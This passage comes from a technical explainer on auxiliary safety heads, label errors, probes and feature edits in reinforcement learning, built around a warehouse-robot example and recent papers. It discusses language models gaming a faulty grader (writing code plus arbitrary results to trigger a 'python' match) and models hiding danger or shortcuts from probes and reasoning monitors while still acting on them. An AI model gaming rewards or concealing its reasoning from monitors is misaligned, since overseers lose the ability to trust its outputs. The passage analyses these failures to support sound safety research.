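$$R = R_{\text{task}} - k\,\max\big(0, \cos(h, d)\big)$$

Here d is the harmful direction and k is 16 in the main results. The hidden state h comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the policy's text up to the start of a search. This penalty returned search safety to the original models' level with little loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Training needed no harmful examples, because around a tenth of ordinary searches already fell slightly on the harmful side.

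The penalty is a reward term, not an auxiliary loss. No head learns to predict harm, and no gradient passes from the penalty into the hidden states it is computed from, because those belong to the frozen copy. The policy changes only because some of its text receives less reward, so the penalty can change which policy is best, as the parking bonus did for the robot.

The paper's random-direction control is weak evidence that the choice of direction matters. Training with a random direction restored no safety, but that direction's cosine with the hidden states was never positive in 30,016 training queries, so the penalty was always zero. Reversing the direction would have penalised nearly every query. A fair control would use an unrelated direction that triggers the penalty about as often and as strongly as the harmful one. The researchers also trained each configuration with a single seed.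 They tested the repaired models with the same trigger that had exposed the problem, so an attack designed around the penalty might still succeed.

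## What happens when the auxiliary target is wrong

Both human preference labels and the automatic labels used to train a robot's safety head contain mistakes. Random errors usually harm the encoder least, because they weaken the difference between hazards and safe floor without removing it. Labeling the same hazard "safe" every time can do more harm. This can happen when a detector misses one kind of obstacle, the agent has learned to avoid the hazard, or bootstrapping underestimates its cost. An accurate label can do similar harm if it measures the wrong quantity.

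### Two detectors with the same accuracy

Suppose the warehouse labels its training images with an automatic hazard detector. Hazards appear in 2% of the images. The detector catches 70% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe images. In 10,000 images, that gives 140 correct hazard labels and 98 false ones, so about 59% of the hazard labels are right.

Suppose 60 of the 200 hazards are made of glass. The table compares a detector that misses hazards at random with one that misses every glass hazard and no others.

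| Image | Number | Hazard labels, random misses | Head learns | Hazard labels, glass missed | Head learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallets, forklifts and other hazards | 140 | 98 | 0.70 | 140 | 1.00 |
| Glass obstacles | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe floor | 9,800 | 98 | 0.01 | 98 | 0.01 |

Both detectors catch 70% of hazards and have the same false alarm rate, so their overall accuracy is the same. A head trained with cross-entropy learns how often images like the current one carry a hazard label. If the misses are random, it predicts 0.70 for every hazard and 0.01 for safe floor. The predictions for hazards are too low, but the head still needs features that separate hazards from floor. The gap between the two predictions is 0.69, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, known as Youden's index. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty automatic graders for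 language models, uses this index to measure how much signal remains after random errors.

With the second detector, the head learns to predict that glass is as safe as empty floor, and more data only reinforces the error. The wrong labels also affect the encoder. Early in training, glass and pallets might share a feature, such as an edge that rises from the floor, so the head might give a glass obstacle a hazard probability of 0.9. Because the label is 0, the error of 0.9 pushes the encoder to represent glass less like a pallet. The encoder could still represent glass and floor differently, but this loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

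Statisticians study this problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data. The simplest assumption, which *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls the most common, is that the labelled positives are a random sample of all the true positives. A survey, *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), gives the more general case, in which the chance of a label depends on the example's attributes x:

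$$e(x) = \Pr(s=1 \mid x, y=1)$$

Here y = 1 means the image contains a hazard, s = 1 means it has a hazard label, and e(x) is the probability that a hazard gets a label. For the first detector, e(x) is 0.7 for every hazard, so an engineer who removes the false alarms can divide by 0.7 to recover the true probability. For the second, e(x) is 1 for pallets and 0 for glass, so this correction is impossible for glass. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) found in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that allowing for biased labelling improved classifiers even when they did not know how the bias arose. That might help if the second detector caught a tenth of the glass, but reweighting can't recover a hazard that has no positive labels.

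### Labels that disappear as the robot improves

A head that predicts whether the robot will collide within 20 steps can lose most of its positive labels as the robot learns to avoid collisions. At first, the robot might hit the pallet on a quarter of its approaches, so images of the pallet have an average label of 0.25. Once it has learned to steer around pallets, it might collide on 1% of approaches, the same rate as in an open aisle. Every label is still correct, but images of pallets and open aisles now have the same average label. Training the head no longer pushes the encoder to represent the pallet, although the policy depends on that feature to steer. If the feature fades, the robot will start hitting pallets again, which will produce more positive labels.

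*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that agents forgot dangerous states and periodically returned to them. Language models have a version of the same problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) examines a method that grades each reasoning step by whether the model later reaches the right answer. The method gives a wrong step a good grade if the model later corrects itself, and a correct step a bad grade if the later reasoning fails.

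An engineer can avoid this by predicting something that doesn't depend on the policy, such as the distance to the pallet, or by defining the danger under a fixed response. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) labels an action as hazardous if a simulated ball hits something during the action or while braking afterwards. The braking rule never changes, so the label for a given situation and action doesn't change either.

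### Slow dangers and short horizons

With a finite prediction horizon, the failure label can miss a danger that develops slowly. Suppose a bearing in the robot's wheel starts to overheat 200 steps before the wheel locks. With a horizon of 20 steps, the label is 0 for the first 180 steps, or 90% of the time in which a warning would be useful. The head therefore learns to treat a warm bearing like a cold one until the wheel is about to lock. SRPL's forecasts have the same limit. A longer horizon covers more of the build-up, but the label then depends on more of the robot's later actions.

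The best warning window may also differ between hazards. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) tested intrinsic fear, a method that treats the states within a fixed number of steps before a failure as dangerous. On two navigation tasks with stationary traps, intrinsic fear had the fewest failures of nine methods, at 14% and 10% of the worst method's total. When the traps moved, it had 70% of the worst method's total, while the other safety methods had 5–17%. The window may not explain this difference, because the researchers did not vary it and intrinsic fear ran on a different learning algorithm from the others.

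### Cost estimates that come out too low

A bootstrapped cost target can be too low even if the cost signal is perfect. Suppose the robot has two routes, each with a true future cost of 0.2, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. An agent that is over its cost budget picks the route with the lower estimate. That estimate is 0.1 three times out of four and 0.3 otherwise, so it averages 0.15. Neither route's estimate is biased, but the lower of the two is. Gao and colleagues give the general inequality, where the errors ε average zero:

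$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a}\big(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a\big)\Big] \le \min_{a} Q_C(s,a)$$

Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. With γ = 0.9, the target for the state before the choice is 0.045 too low, and any choice made there adds its own error. The same noise makes reward estimates too high, because agents pick the action with the highest one. Underestimated costs and overestimated rewards both favour risky actions. The encoder may also be trained on similar cost targets for hazardous and safe states.

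Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low for both CPO and a Lagrangian method. Their fix stores states that recently incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to similar states. The extra cost shrinks when the estimates rise above the costs observed in sampled runs. On eight simulated tasks with six seeds each, this reduced violations while keeping returns similar to those of rival methods. Adding a constant to the estimates worked less well. It lowered performance, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

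The memory stores only states that the cost signal has marked, so if the signal misses glass collisions, the memory will not include them. Gao and colleagues assume a noise-free cost signal in their experiments and acknowledge that real signals may be inaccurate.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a simpler approach, training four cost critics and using the highest estimate. In the two-route example, taking the higher of two independent estimates for each route raises the average estimated cost of the chosen route from 0.15 to 0.21, close to the true 0.2. Taking the highest of four raises it to 0.28, which makes the agent too cautious. Critics trained on the same faulty labels are also likely to all assign glass a low cost, in which case the highest estimate is still too low.

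### A small average bias can hide a missed hazard

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) measured a cost head's bias by logging the predicted and actual cost of the same batches during training. Their agents train mostly on episodes simulated by a learned model of the environment, and the cost head takes that model's features as input. On three simulated robot tasks, the average absolute difference between predicted and actual cost was only 0.001 to 0.004 per step.

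The complete model was much less accurate. In 17 of 18 runs, it predicted too little cost over 14 imagined steps. The shortfall averaged 33% of the real cost in a StarCraft battle and 35% in one robot setting, where it ranged from 4% to 68% between runs. An exact formula splits the gap between real and imagined cost into two parts:

$$J_C - \hat J_C = \sum_{t=0}^{13}\gamma^t\big(B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big)$$

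B_c is the cost head's average error. B_V is the error from predicting the wrong next state, measured by its effect on the remaining cost. In the StarCraft battle, the cost head's bias was less than 1% of the real cost, but the next-state errors also made the predicted future cost too low. Testing only the cost head on recorded states would miss most of this error.

A head can have a small average bias and still miss an entire kind of hazard. In the warehouse example, the head that learned nothing about glass predicts an average hazard rate of 2.38%, and the true rate is 2%. Its average bias is only 0.0038 because its false alarms offset the glass it misses. The engineer should therefore calculate the bias separately for each kind of hazard. The engineer also needs a reliable record of what happened, because a head trained on the detector's labels will look unbiased if it is checked against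 those same labels.

### Accurate labels of the wrong quantity

Suppose the warehouse fits its range sensors at ankle height. Their readings are accurate, but their beams pass under the raised forks of a forklift. A distance head could learn to predict these readings with almost no error without training the encoder to represent the forks. Better sensors at the same height or more data would not help, because the labels already measure what the engineer asked for.

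Mootz and colleagues show how completely a reasonable target can leave out a hazard. A planner pushes a ball through a small maze with a block in a random position, and a safety filter checks each push. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The planner's encoder learned mainly by latent self-prediction. The researchers compared a filter that reads this encoder's features with two alternatives. For one, they added a safety label to the world model's training loss, and for the other, they trained a separate encoder on safety labels. They set every filter to accept about 2% of hazards.

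| Features the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Matched scenes told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model without safety labels | 30% | 15.3% | 0% |
| World model with safety labels | 32% | 11.6% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 2.9% | 86% |

In each pair of matched scenes, only the position of the block differs, so the same push is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first encoder gave the two scenes almost identical features. Its filter met the overall target of 2% while accepting 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, much as the warehouse detector can catch 70% of hazards but none of the glass. A later head can't fix this, because a filter given the same features and action for two scenes must make the same decision in both. If the warehouse encoder gives glass and empty floor the same features, stopping for the 60 glass images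 also means stopping for the 9,800 safe ones.

Correct safety labels barely helped when they trained the shared encoder. This is discouraging for safety heads, but the experiment tried only an auxiliary weight of 1 and trained that design only once. The separate encoder was also a different type of network, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. The labels also show how easily a safety label can leave something out. During training, they counted contacts that occurred while the robot was braking after a push, but not those during the push itself. The researchers corrected this for the evaluation.

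### Negative transfer and the auxiliary weight

A faulty or irrelevant target can cause negative transfer, in which the main task gets worse because of the auxiliary task. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, separate the cases that a better weight can cure from those that it can't. They define the transfer gain at a given λ as the performance P with the auxiliary task minus the performance without it:

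$$TG(\lambda) = P(\lambda) - P(0)$$

Negative transfer is weak if the gain is negative at the current λ but not at some other positive λ. It is strong if the gain is negative at every positive λ. Reducing λ lessens the harm from strong negative transfer but never makes the head useful, so the engineer should remove the head or change its target.

One study of supervised image tasks found that auxiliary training can help or harm. Adding pictures in other styles to a painting-recognition task improved performance when the auxiliary loss had a small weight and reduced it when the weight was large. For quick line drawings, performance fell at every weight. Conflict between the gradients did not reliably predict harm, which agrees with Liu and Borisyuk's results for navigation agents. Harm was more likely when the auxiliary data moved the training distribution away from the test data. To reduce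 it, the researchers repeatedly trained one copy of the network with the auxiliary task and one without, then averaged the two copies' parameters in the proportion that worked best on validation data. They did not test any of this in reinforcement learning.

The classification depends on what the engineer measures. At every λ, a head that learned to ignore glass might raise the robot's delivery rate, because its other labels are useful, but also increase collisions with glass. A sweep scored on deliveries would show no negative transfer. Similarly, if the validation set contains no glass, an automatic method such as ForkMerge has no data showing that it should reduce the head's influence.

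### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Few reinforcement learning experiments deliberately corrupt an auxiliary head's labels. In one of them, Wang's shuffled predictions helped about as much as the correct ones, but success at household tasks doesn't show whether the features stopped representing a hazard. The closest safety experiments corrupt the labels for a cost that the agent has to limit, rather than labels that only shape a shared encoder.

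Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, trained driving agents on recorded episodes in which a program had marked the first unsafe step. To test the effect of labeling errors, they moved the mark by up to 15 steps or flipped the safe or unsafe label of 20% of the episodes. Their method trains a model to predict an episode's total cost and treats each rise in the prediction as the cost of that step. The errors affected its violation rate less than they affected the rates of two methods that learn more directly from the marked step. Returns stayed stable in every case, so monitoring only the return would not have revealed the effect on violations. The study used three seeds, and its errors were random, so it doesn't test anything like the glass case.

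The same error rate can harm a learned cost model much more in one task than in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns costs from human comparisons and measures how far the learned distribution of costs is from the true one. Raising the share of wrong comparisons from 0% to 30% increased this distance from 16.8 to 82.8 in a robot navigation task, but only from 5.9 to 9.4 in a driving task. The paper suggests this is because lane lines and limits on the distance between vehicles constrain the driving costs more tightly.

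Outside reinforcement learning, *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (2020) trained a regression model with 100 auxiliary tasks whose labels were increasingly noisy. A small network learned to weight the tasks, and its weights reflected how noisy each one was. Such a network learns to weight auxiliary tasks by whether they help the main one, so if collisions barely affect the robot's reward, training will do little to reduce the weight of a head that misses glass.

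### When the prediction also controls actions or reward

If a head only shapes features, other losses can limit the damage. The robot loses three steps when it hits a glass obstacle, so the value loss still trains the encoder to some extent to distinguish glass from empty floor. A smaller λ also reduces the effect of the faulty labels. Neither safeguard corrects the head's output, so if a filter uses that output to approve actions, a missed hazard leads directly to a collision.

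The filter can also make collisions more frequent with the hazards it fails to recognise. Suppose the robot chooses at random between a clear aisle, one with a pallet and one with a glass obstacle, and hits whatever is in its way. Without a filter, it hits glass on a third of its trips. A filter that recognises only the pallet stops the robot from choosing that aisle, so the robot hits glass on half of its trips. Total collisions still fall from two thirds of trips to half, so the increase in glass collisions is visible only if they are counted separately.

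A safety filter that relies on a world model's predictions can also fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model in a situation outside its training data predicted that a robot close to failure would jump to a safe state. A filter that relied on this prediction could allow an action that leads to the failure.

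A cost budget doesn't solve the problem either. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with two actions. The safe one has no reward and no cost, while the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The cost head predicts 0 for both. Each real violation raises the multiplier on cost, but because the predicted costs are equal, the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action however large the multiplier becomes.

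When the faulty output enters the reward, training favours the errors. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding faults to the grader used to train language models on arithmetic. Moderate random errors, and faults that rejected correct answers in a certain format, delayed learning but hardly changed the final performance. Wrongly accepted answers did more harm. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write code followed by an arbitrary result, and their true score fell almost to zero. A missed hazard is the robot's equivalent of a wrongly accepted answer,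 because the robot escapes a penalty it should have received.

Errors in a reward can do harm even when a policy can't exploit them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft using comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Independently flipping about 25% of the comparisons cut the final return from 262 to 70 for an agent without a critic, but made no difference to one with a critic. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that five proposed improvements to GRPO gave no significant protection against noisy labels in mathematics training. On difficult competition problems, the models trained on noisy data showed signs of collapse after 400 steps.

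The training records may not reveal any of this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if the grader's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness, no monitor can tell whether some accepted answers are wrong, because the records would be the same if they were all right. Correct labels for a checked sample of accepted answers can distinguish the two cases. The researchers use these labels to train the policy away from accepted errors and towards correct answers, which works if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward. In the warehouse, some outside evidence is already available because hitting glass delays the robot. Runs that lose three steps without a recorded collision are a good place to look for missing labels.

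### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Leave uncertain labels out of the loss | Random errors where the detector has low confidence | Confident omissions, such as glass rated as clear floor |
| Add an independent label source | Hazards that only the first source misses | Blind spots that both sources share, and collision labels that disappear as the policy improves |
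| Lower λ over time | Weak negative transfer, noise late in training, and labels that fade as the robot gets safer | Features the encoder has already merged, and strong negative transfer |
| Put a stop-gradient below the head | Damage to the encoder from any faulty label | Wrong predictions, which still matter if they control actions or reward |
| Check a sample by hand | Systematic omissions and labels of the wrong quantity | Hazards too rare to be in the sample, and cost estimates that are biased low by bootstrapping |

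A second source of labels is independent only if it fails for different reasons than the first. A second camera may miss glass just as the first one does, but a bump sensor that registers 90% of all collisions would label most of the glass the robot hits. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a second sensor on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax overheated, but a colour camera reveals little about temperature. With a safety filter trained on colour images, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. After the researchers also trained the model to predict thermal images, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, still using only its colour camera.

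The extra target added no information about overheating to the colour features. The robot lifted the pan earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than a robot with a thermal camera did. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how to tell when the danger was close. The experiment can't show whether the gain came from better features or from better predictions of what each action would do.

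Researchers can also use checked examples to set a filter's threshold, but a stricter threshold can block more safe actions. In another task, Kim and colleagues had the robot tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In over half of the cases where rice spilled, the model, using only a camera, had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. The researchers used 50 known spills to choose a stricter threshold. The robot then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, but it refused to tilt an empty bottle in 82% of trials, compared with 40% for a robot with a touch sensor.

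A hand-checked sample has to be large enough to contain the missed hazard. Of the 9,762 warehouse images the second detector labels safe, 60 contain glass, or about 0.6%. A random sample of 100 would include no glass more than half the time, and the engineer would need about 490 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one with glass. The person checking should also compare the images with a record of what was in the aisle, because an obstacle the detector can't find in a camera image may be just as hard for a person to see.

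## Checking that a safety feature is encoded and used

Correct labels don't guarantee a safer robot either. If the warehouse repairs its labels and the new safety head classifies 99% of test images correctly, the robot could still hit things, because the safety head and the policy head use the features separately. If the policy head gives the hazard feature no weight, the robot drives the same way whether or not the encoder has detected a hazard. The safety head may also have learned the wrong cue. If staff put an orange cone beside every wet patch in the training aisles, the head can identify wet patches by detecting cones, and it will then miss an unmarked spill.

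Four checks can expose these faults. The engineer tests the head on kinds of hazard absent from its training data, fits a probe to the frozen features, changes the hazard feature to see whether values and actions change with it, and watches the robot drive where hazards appear without their usual cues or the cues appear without hazards.

### New kinds of hazard

Test images usually come from the same aisles as the training images and contain the same pallets. For a harder test, the engineer can leave one kind of hazard, such as ladders, out of training and measure how often the finished head detects it, then repeat this for each kind. The omitted kind should look different from the rest, since a head trained on brown pallets will probably recognise blue ones. The test labels also need a better source than the detector that missed every glass obstacle, or the test won't reveal that the head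 misses them too.

With hazards in 2% of the images, a head that always answers "safe" is already 98% accurate. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects probe scores for this with a quantity called recovery, which works for heads too:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}}$$

Here acc is the accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. For the head with 99% accuracy, recovery is 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. The engineer should also report the detection rate for each kind of hazard at one fixed false alarm rate. If the head detects 95% of pallets but only 30% of ladders, it has probably not learned a general feature for blocked aisles. The encoder may still represent ladders in a way that this head doesn't use, and a probe can test for that.

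### A probe on frozen features

To fit a probe, the engineer freezes the encoder, records its features for a set of labelled images, and trains a simple model to predict the label from the features. The probe's test images must come from runs it was not trained on.

A probe can succeed by working out the answer itself, even if the encoder did nothing useful. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this in a study of Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The smallest probes had only 160 weights, so they had little capacity to work out a plan themselves. Probes fitted to the raw observation also did far worse than probes fitted to the agent's features.

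To judge an auxiliary head, the engineer needs to compare its encoder with the encoder of an agent trained without the head, and with an untrained network. Invented results for the robot might be:

| Features | Recovery, familiar hazards | Recovery, ladders |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Agent trained without the head | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Agent trained with the head | 0.90 | 0.52 |

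Even a network with random weights preserves much of the information in the image, which explains the first row. Learning to deliver parcels raises recovery by 0.25 for familiar hazards, and the safety head raises it by another 0.30. For ladders, the head adds almost nothing, although a recovery of 0.52 might look encouraging without the other rows for comparison. An agent trained on placebo labels would make a useful fourth row. The test should use the same images for every network, because a robot that has learned to avoid hazards rarely records them up close.

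### The hidden-automaton study

Allchin's study, from July 2026, shows why the agent without the head is important in this comparison. The agent's task is to steer a finite automaton, a machine with a few states. At each step the machine receives a 0 or a 1. The agent chooses the symbol half the time, and otherwise it is random. The agent sees every symbol but never the machine's state, and it earns a reward of 1 only if the machine finishes in an accepting state. One family of machines reads the symbols as a binary number and tracks the remainder after division by k. With k = 5, the symbols 1, 0, 1 give the numbers 1, 2 and 5 in turn, so the state goes from 1 to 2 to 0.

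Allchin knew each machine's rules, and so could calculate the best possible success rate and probe for the true state. One version of the agent had an auxiliary head that predicted this state. This target is "privileged" because a deployed agent would have no access to it. The table gives reward as a fraction of the best possible, averaged over five seeds. The probe's gap is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

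| States (k) | Reward, PPO alone | Change in reward with state head | Probe gap of PPO alone, as a share of the gap with the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 55% |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 31% |

With two or three states, PPO learned most of the same information without the head, so adding the head barely increased the reward. With more states, PPO learned less from the reward alone, and the head helped more. Similarly, the warehouse robot might learn about pallets without a safety head if hitting them often delays its deliveries. In that case, the robot wouldn't need the head, even though the head's predictions would still be accurate.

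A further experiment separated the effect of a head from the effect of the information it predicts. On the five-state counter, the agent received an extra symbol at each step, which identified the true state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. An auxiliary head predicted this symbol before it appeared. Over five matched seeds, the agent's reward was 0.90 with the symbol alone and 0.93 with the head as well. When the symbol was always random, the reward was 0.50, so most of the gain came from the observation. The size of the observation's effect is uncertain, because the 0.50 figure comes from three seeds and the table's five-seed figure for plain PPO is 0.72. A warehouse that installs a range sensor and a distance head together should therefore also test the sensor without the head.

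The head helped more on sequences of 65 to 128 symbols, much longer than the 4 to 32 used in training, raising the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. However, results with the head varied widely between seeds. The larger gain on unfamiliar lengths is a reason to repeat the robot comparison in an unfamiliar layout before deciding that the head is useless.

Poor reward alone did not show what had gone wrong. On one task, the probe read the state well, with a gap of 0.62, but the reward was only 0.41. On another, based on the check digit in product barcodes, the reward was about as low as it could reasonably be, and the probe was near chance, with a gap of 0.03. A robot with the first problem has the information and needs better policy training, while a robot with the second might benefit from a safety head.

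Allchin also found a warning sign that an engineer can look for before training. In some machines, no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same state, so every earlier symbol still matters. Agents failed to encode the state in 86 of 103 such machines, compared with 20 of 50 others. The robot would face a similar problem if each passing forklift switched a gate between open and closed, because it would have to keep track of every forklift to know whether the gate was open.

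For a pretrained language model, a probe's accuracy should be compared with its accuracy before training on the task. When Allchin adapted the seven-state counter for Qwen2.5-3B, a probe identified the state with 87% accuracy before any such training, where guessing would give about 14%. During training, one model's reward fell to 0.06, below the 0.18 of random play, while the probe still identified the state with 78% accuracy. Compared only with chance, that 78% would look like evidence that training had taught the model the state, but the probe was more accurate before training began.

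### Small traces of hidden cards

*SkyNet* (Haile, 2026) added two auxiliary heads to MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. One head predicted the winner and the other predicted each player's final rank in Skyjo, a card game in which most cards start face down and the lowest total wins. The improvement in the probes was real but small. The agent with the added heads won only 36% of 1,000 games against plain MuZero after 125 rounds of training, but 75.3% after 1,000 rounds.

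Haile then fitted linear probes to frozen features from 150 games to test whether the features contained information about the face-down cards. Haile scored the probes by R², the share of the variance they explain, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and a negative value is worse. Probes on plain MuZero's features had negative scores for both the agent's own hidden cards and the opponent's. Probes on SkyNet's features scored 0.076 for the agent's own cards and 0.168 for the opponent's, so their typical errors were only about 4% and 9% smaller than from guessing the average.

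It's also unclear whether the heads caused the improvement. The positive values appeared only after a layer that specifies which player's perspective the network takes. Before that layer, SkyNet's features did no better than guessing, even though the heads' losses had also trained those features. Haile did not train a version with only the heads or only the extra layer.

### Changing the feature

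A probe shows that information is present, but the policy may not use it. To find out, the engineer can change the hazard feature inside the network and leave the camera image alone. Let h be the features for an image and d the direction that separates blocked aisles from clear ones, scaled to length 1. The edited features are

$$h' = h + (b - h\cdot d)\,d$$

This replaces the original reading along d with b and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. Setting b to the typical reading for a blocked aisle inserts the signal for a pallet. Setting it to the average reading over all images removes the difference between blocked and clear aisles along d.

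Suppose the reading is 0.5 for a clear aisle and −0.5 for a blocked one. The value head gives it a weight of 0.2, and the policy turns it into a preference for driving straight on. Editing a clear image to read as blocked could have any of these results:

| What uses the feature | Value, before and after | Probability of driving straight, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Value head and policy head | 0.73 → 0.53 | 0.88 → 0.12 |
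| Value head only | 0.73 → 0.53 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.88 → 0.88 |

In the middle row, the predicted return falls when the robot detects the pallet, but the robot still drives toward it. A test that measured only values could easily miss this. If the policy and value function have separate encoders, the engineer has to edit both.

Almost any large edit can disturb a network, so the engineer should also edit a random direction by the same amount. Allchin did this with seven agents trained with auxiliary heads. Editing the encoded state changed the agent's action to the one the new state called for in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random directions. In five PPO agents trained without a head, on a task where probes could read the state, the range was 4–47%, compared with 4–7% for random directions. Two of those five were no more sensitive to state edits than to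 random ones. Agents with the same training and equally readable features can therefore differ in whether they use them. Bush and colleagues also altered the Sokoban agent's internal plan and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different one.

The edit has to target the feature in question. Haile switched off SkyNet's player-perspective layer during play, and the intact agent beat the altered one in 81.1% of 1,000 games. This shows that the trained agent depends on that layer, but not that it uses the layer's faint traces of hidden cards, because the layer also carries much other information.

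A lack of effect is also inconclusive, because the encoder may hold a second copy of the information. After removing the direction d, the engineer should fit a new probe. If the new probe can still detect the pallet, the removal was incomplete. If the edit does have an effect, the engineer should check that it hasn't also changed other information, such as the robot's encoded position in the aisle.

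### Safety features in reward models

Sparse autoencoders can search more widely than probes, which find only what the engineer thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the original from the list. Each number often corresponds to something a person can recognise. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied this method to reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers chosen for their relevance to safety. Their lists had 16,384 entries, of which at most 64 could be nonzero at once.

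To find the entries related to safety, they compared each entry's total activation on preferred answers, h⁺, with its total on rejected answers, h⁻:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant C stops rarely active entries from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring entries for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. The names given to such entries may be misleading. The top-ranked entry was more active in preferred answers, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harm. The entry may respond to the topic of harm, which a good refusal also mentions.

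Shi and colleagues tested the entries by using them to select training data. They scored every pair of answers by how strongly the 32 entries separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, flipped the labels of the highest-scoring 5%, and trained a new reward model. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Which 5% of labels they flipped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
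| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random pairs | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Pairs chosen by the difference in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Pairs chosen by the safety entries | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Flipping the pairs chosen by the safety entries reduced accuracy on safety questions by 20 points without hurting chat performance, so the entries pick out examples that teach safety. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy by about 2 points in both models, but this gain is small and needs to be repeated with more seeds.

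These experiments changed the data rather than the features, so they don't show that an existing reward model relies on the 32 entries when it scores an answer. A direct test would be to set those entries to zero inside the model and check whether it still scores a refusal higher than a harmful answer.

### Separating the hazard from its cue

An intervention can succeed even if the feature detects cones instead of water. If cones stand beside 95% of wet patches and 1% of dry ones, a probe that detects only cones scores 97% on an equal mix of wet and dry floor. Editing the cone feature would also change the robot's action. The engineer therefore needs scenes with cones on dry floor and scenes with wet floor but no cones.

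| Scene | Robot that detects water | Robot that detects cones |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor, cone | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| Dry floor, no cone | Drives straight | Drives straight |
| Wet floor, no cone | Takes the detour | Drives into the water |
| Dry floor, cone | Drives straight | Takes the detour |

The robots differ only in the scenes in the last two rows, and ordinary test data may contain hardly any such scenes. The engineer can stage them in a simulator or on a closed stretch of floor, keeping the lighting, the route and the robot's speed the same. With equal numbers of all four scenes, the cone-detecting probe's accuracy falls to 50%. The same approach works for other cues. For example, a forklift may usually appear with a flashing light, or pallets may nearly always stand on the left.

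The main measure is how often the robot enters the water, recorded by something other than the safety head, such as a wheel-slip sensor. Deliveries should be counted too, because the robot could avoid slipping by staying parked at the loading bay. Even if the robot encounters 30 unmarked wet patches without slipping, its true slip rate could still be about 11%. After 100 patches without a slip, the rate could still be nearly 4%.

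### Keeping the audit out of training

The safety head's accuracy is weak evidence partly because training optimised it directly. If the engineer added a probe's error to the training loss, the probe would become a second safety head. Gradient descent would then make hazards easy for it to detect, whether or not the policy used that information.

Penalising what a probe detects can be worse. Suppose training penalises the robot whenever a probe reads "danger" while the robot is driving fast. Training could lower the penalty by making the robot slow down, or by changing the encoder so that it represents danger in a form the probe can't read. Either way, the engineer would see fewer warnings. A penalty on a language model's written reasoning could fail the same way if the model stopped mentioning shortcuts but kept taking them.

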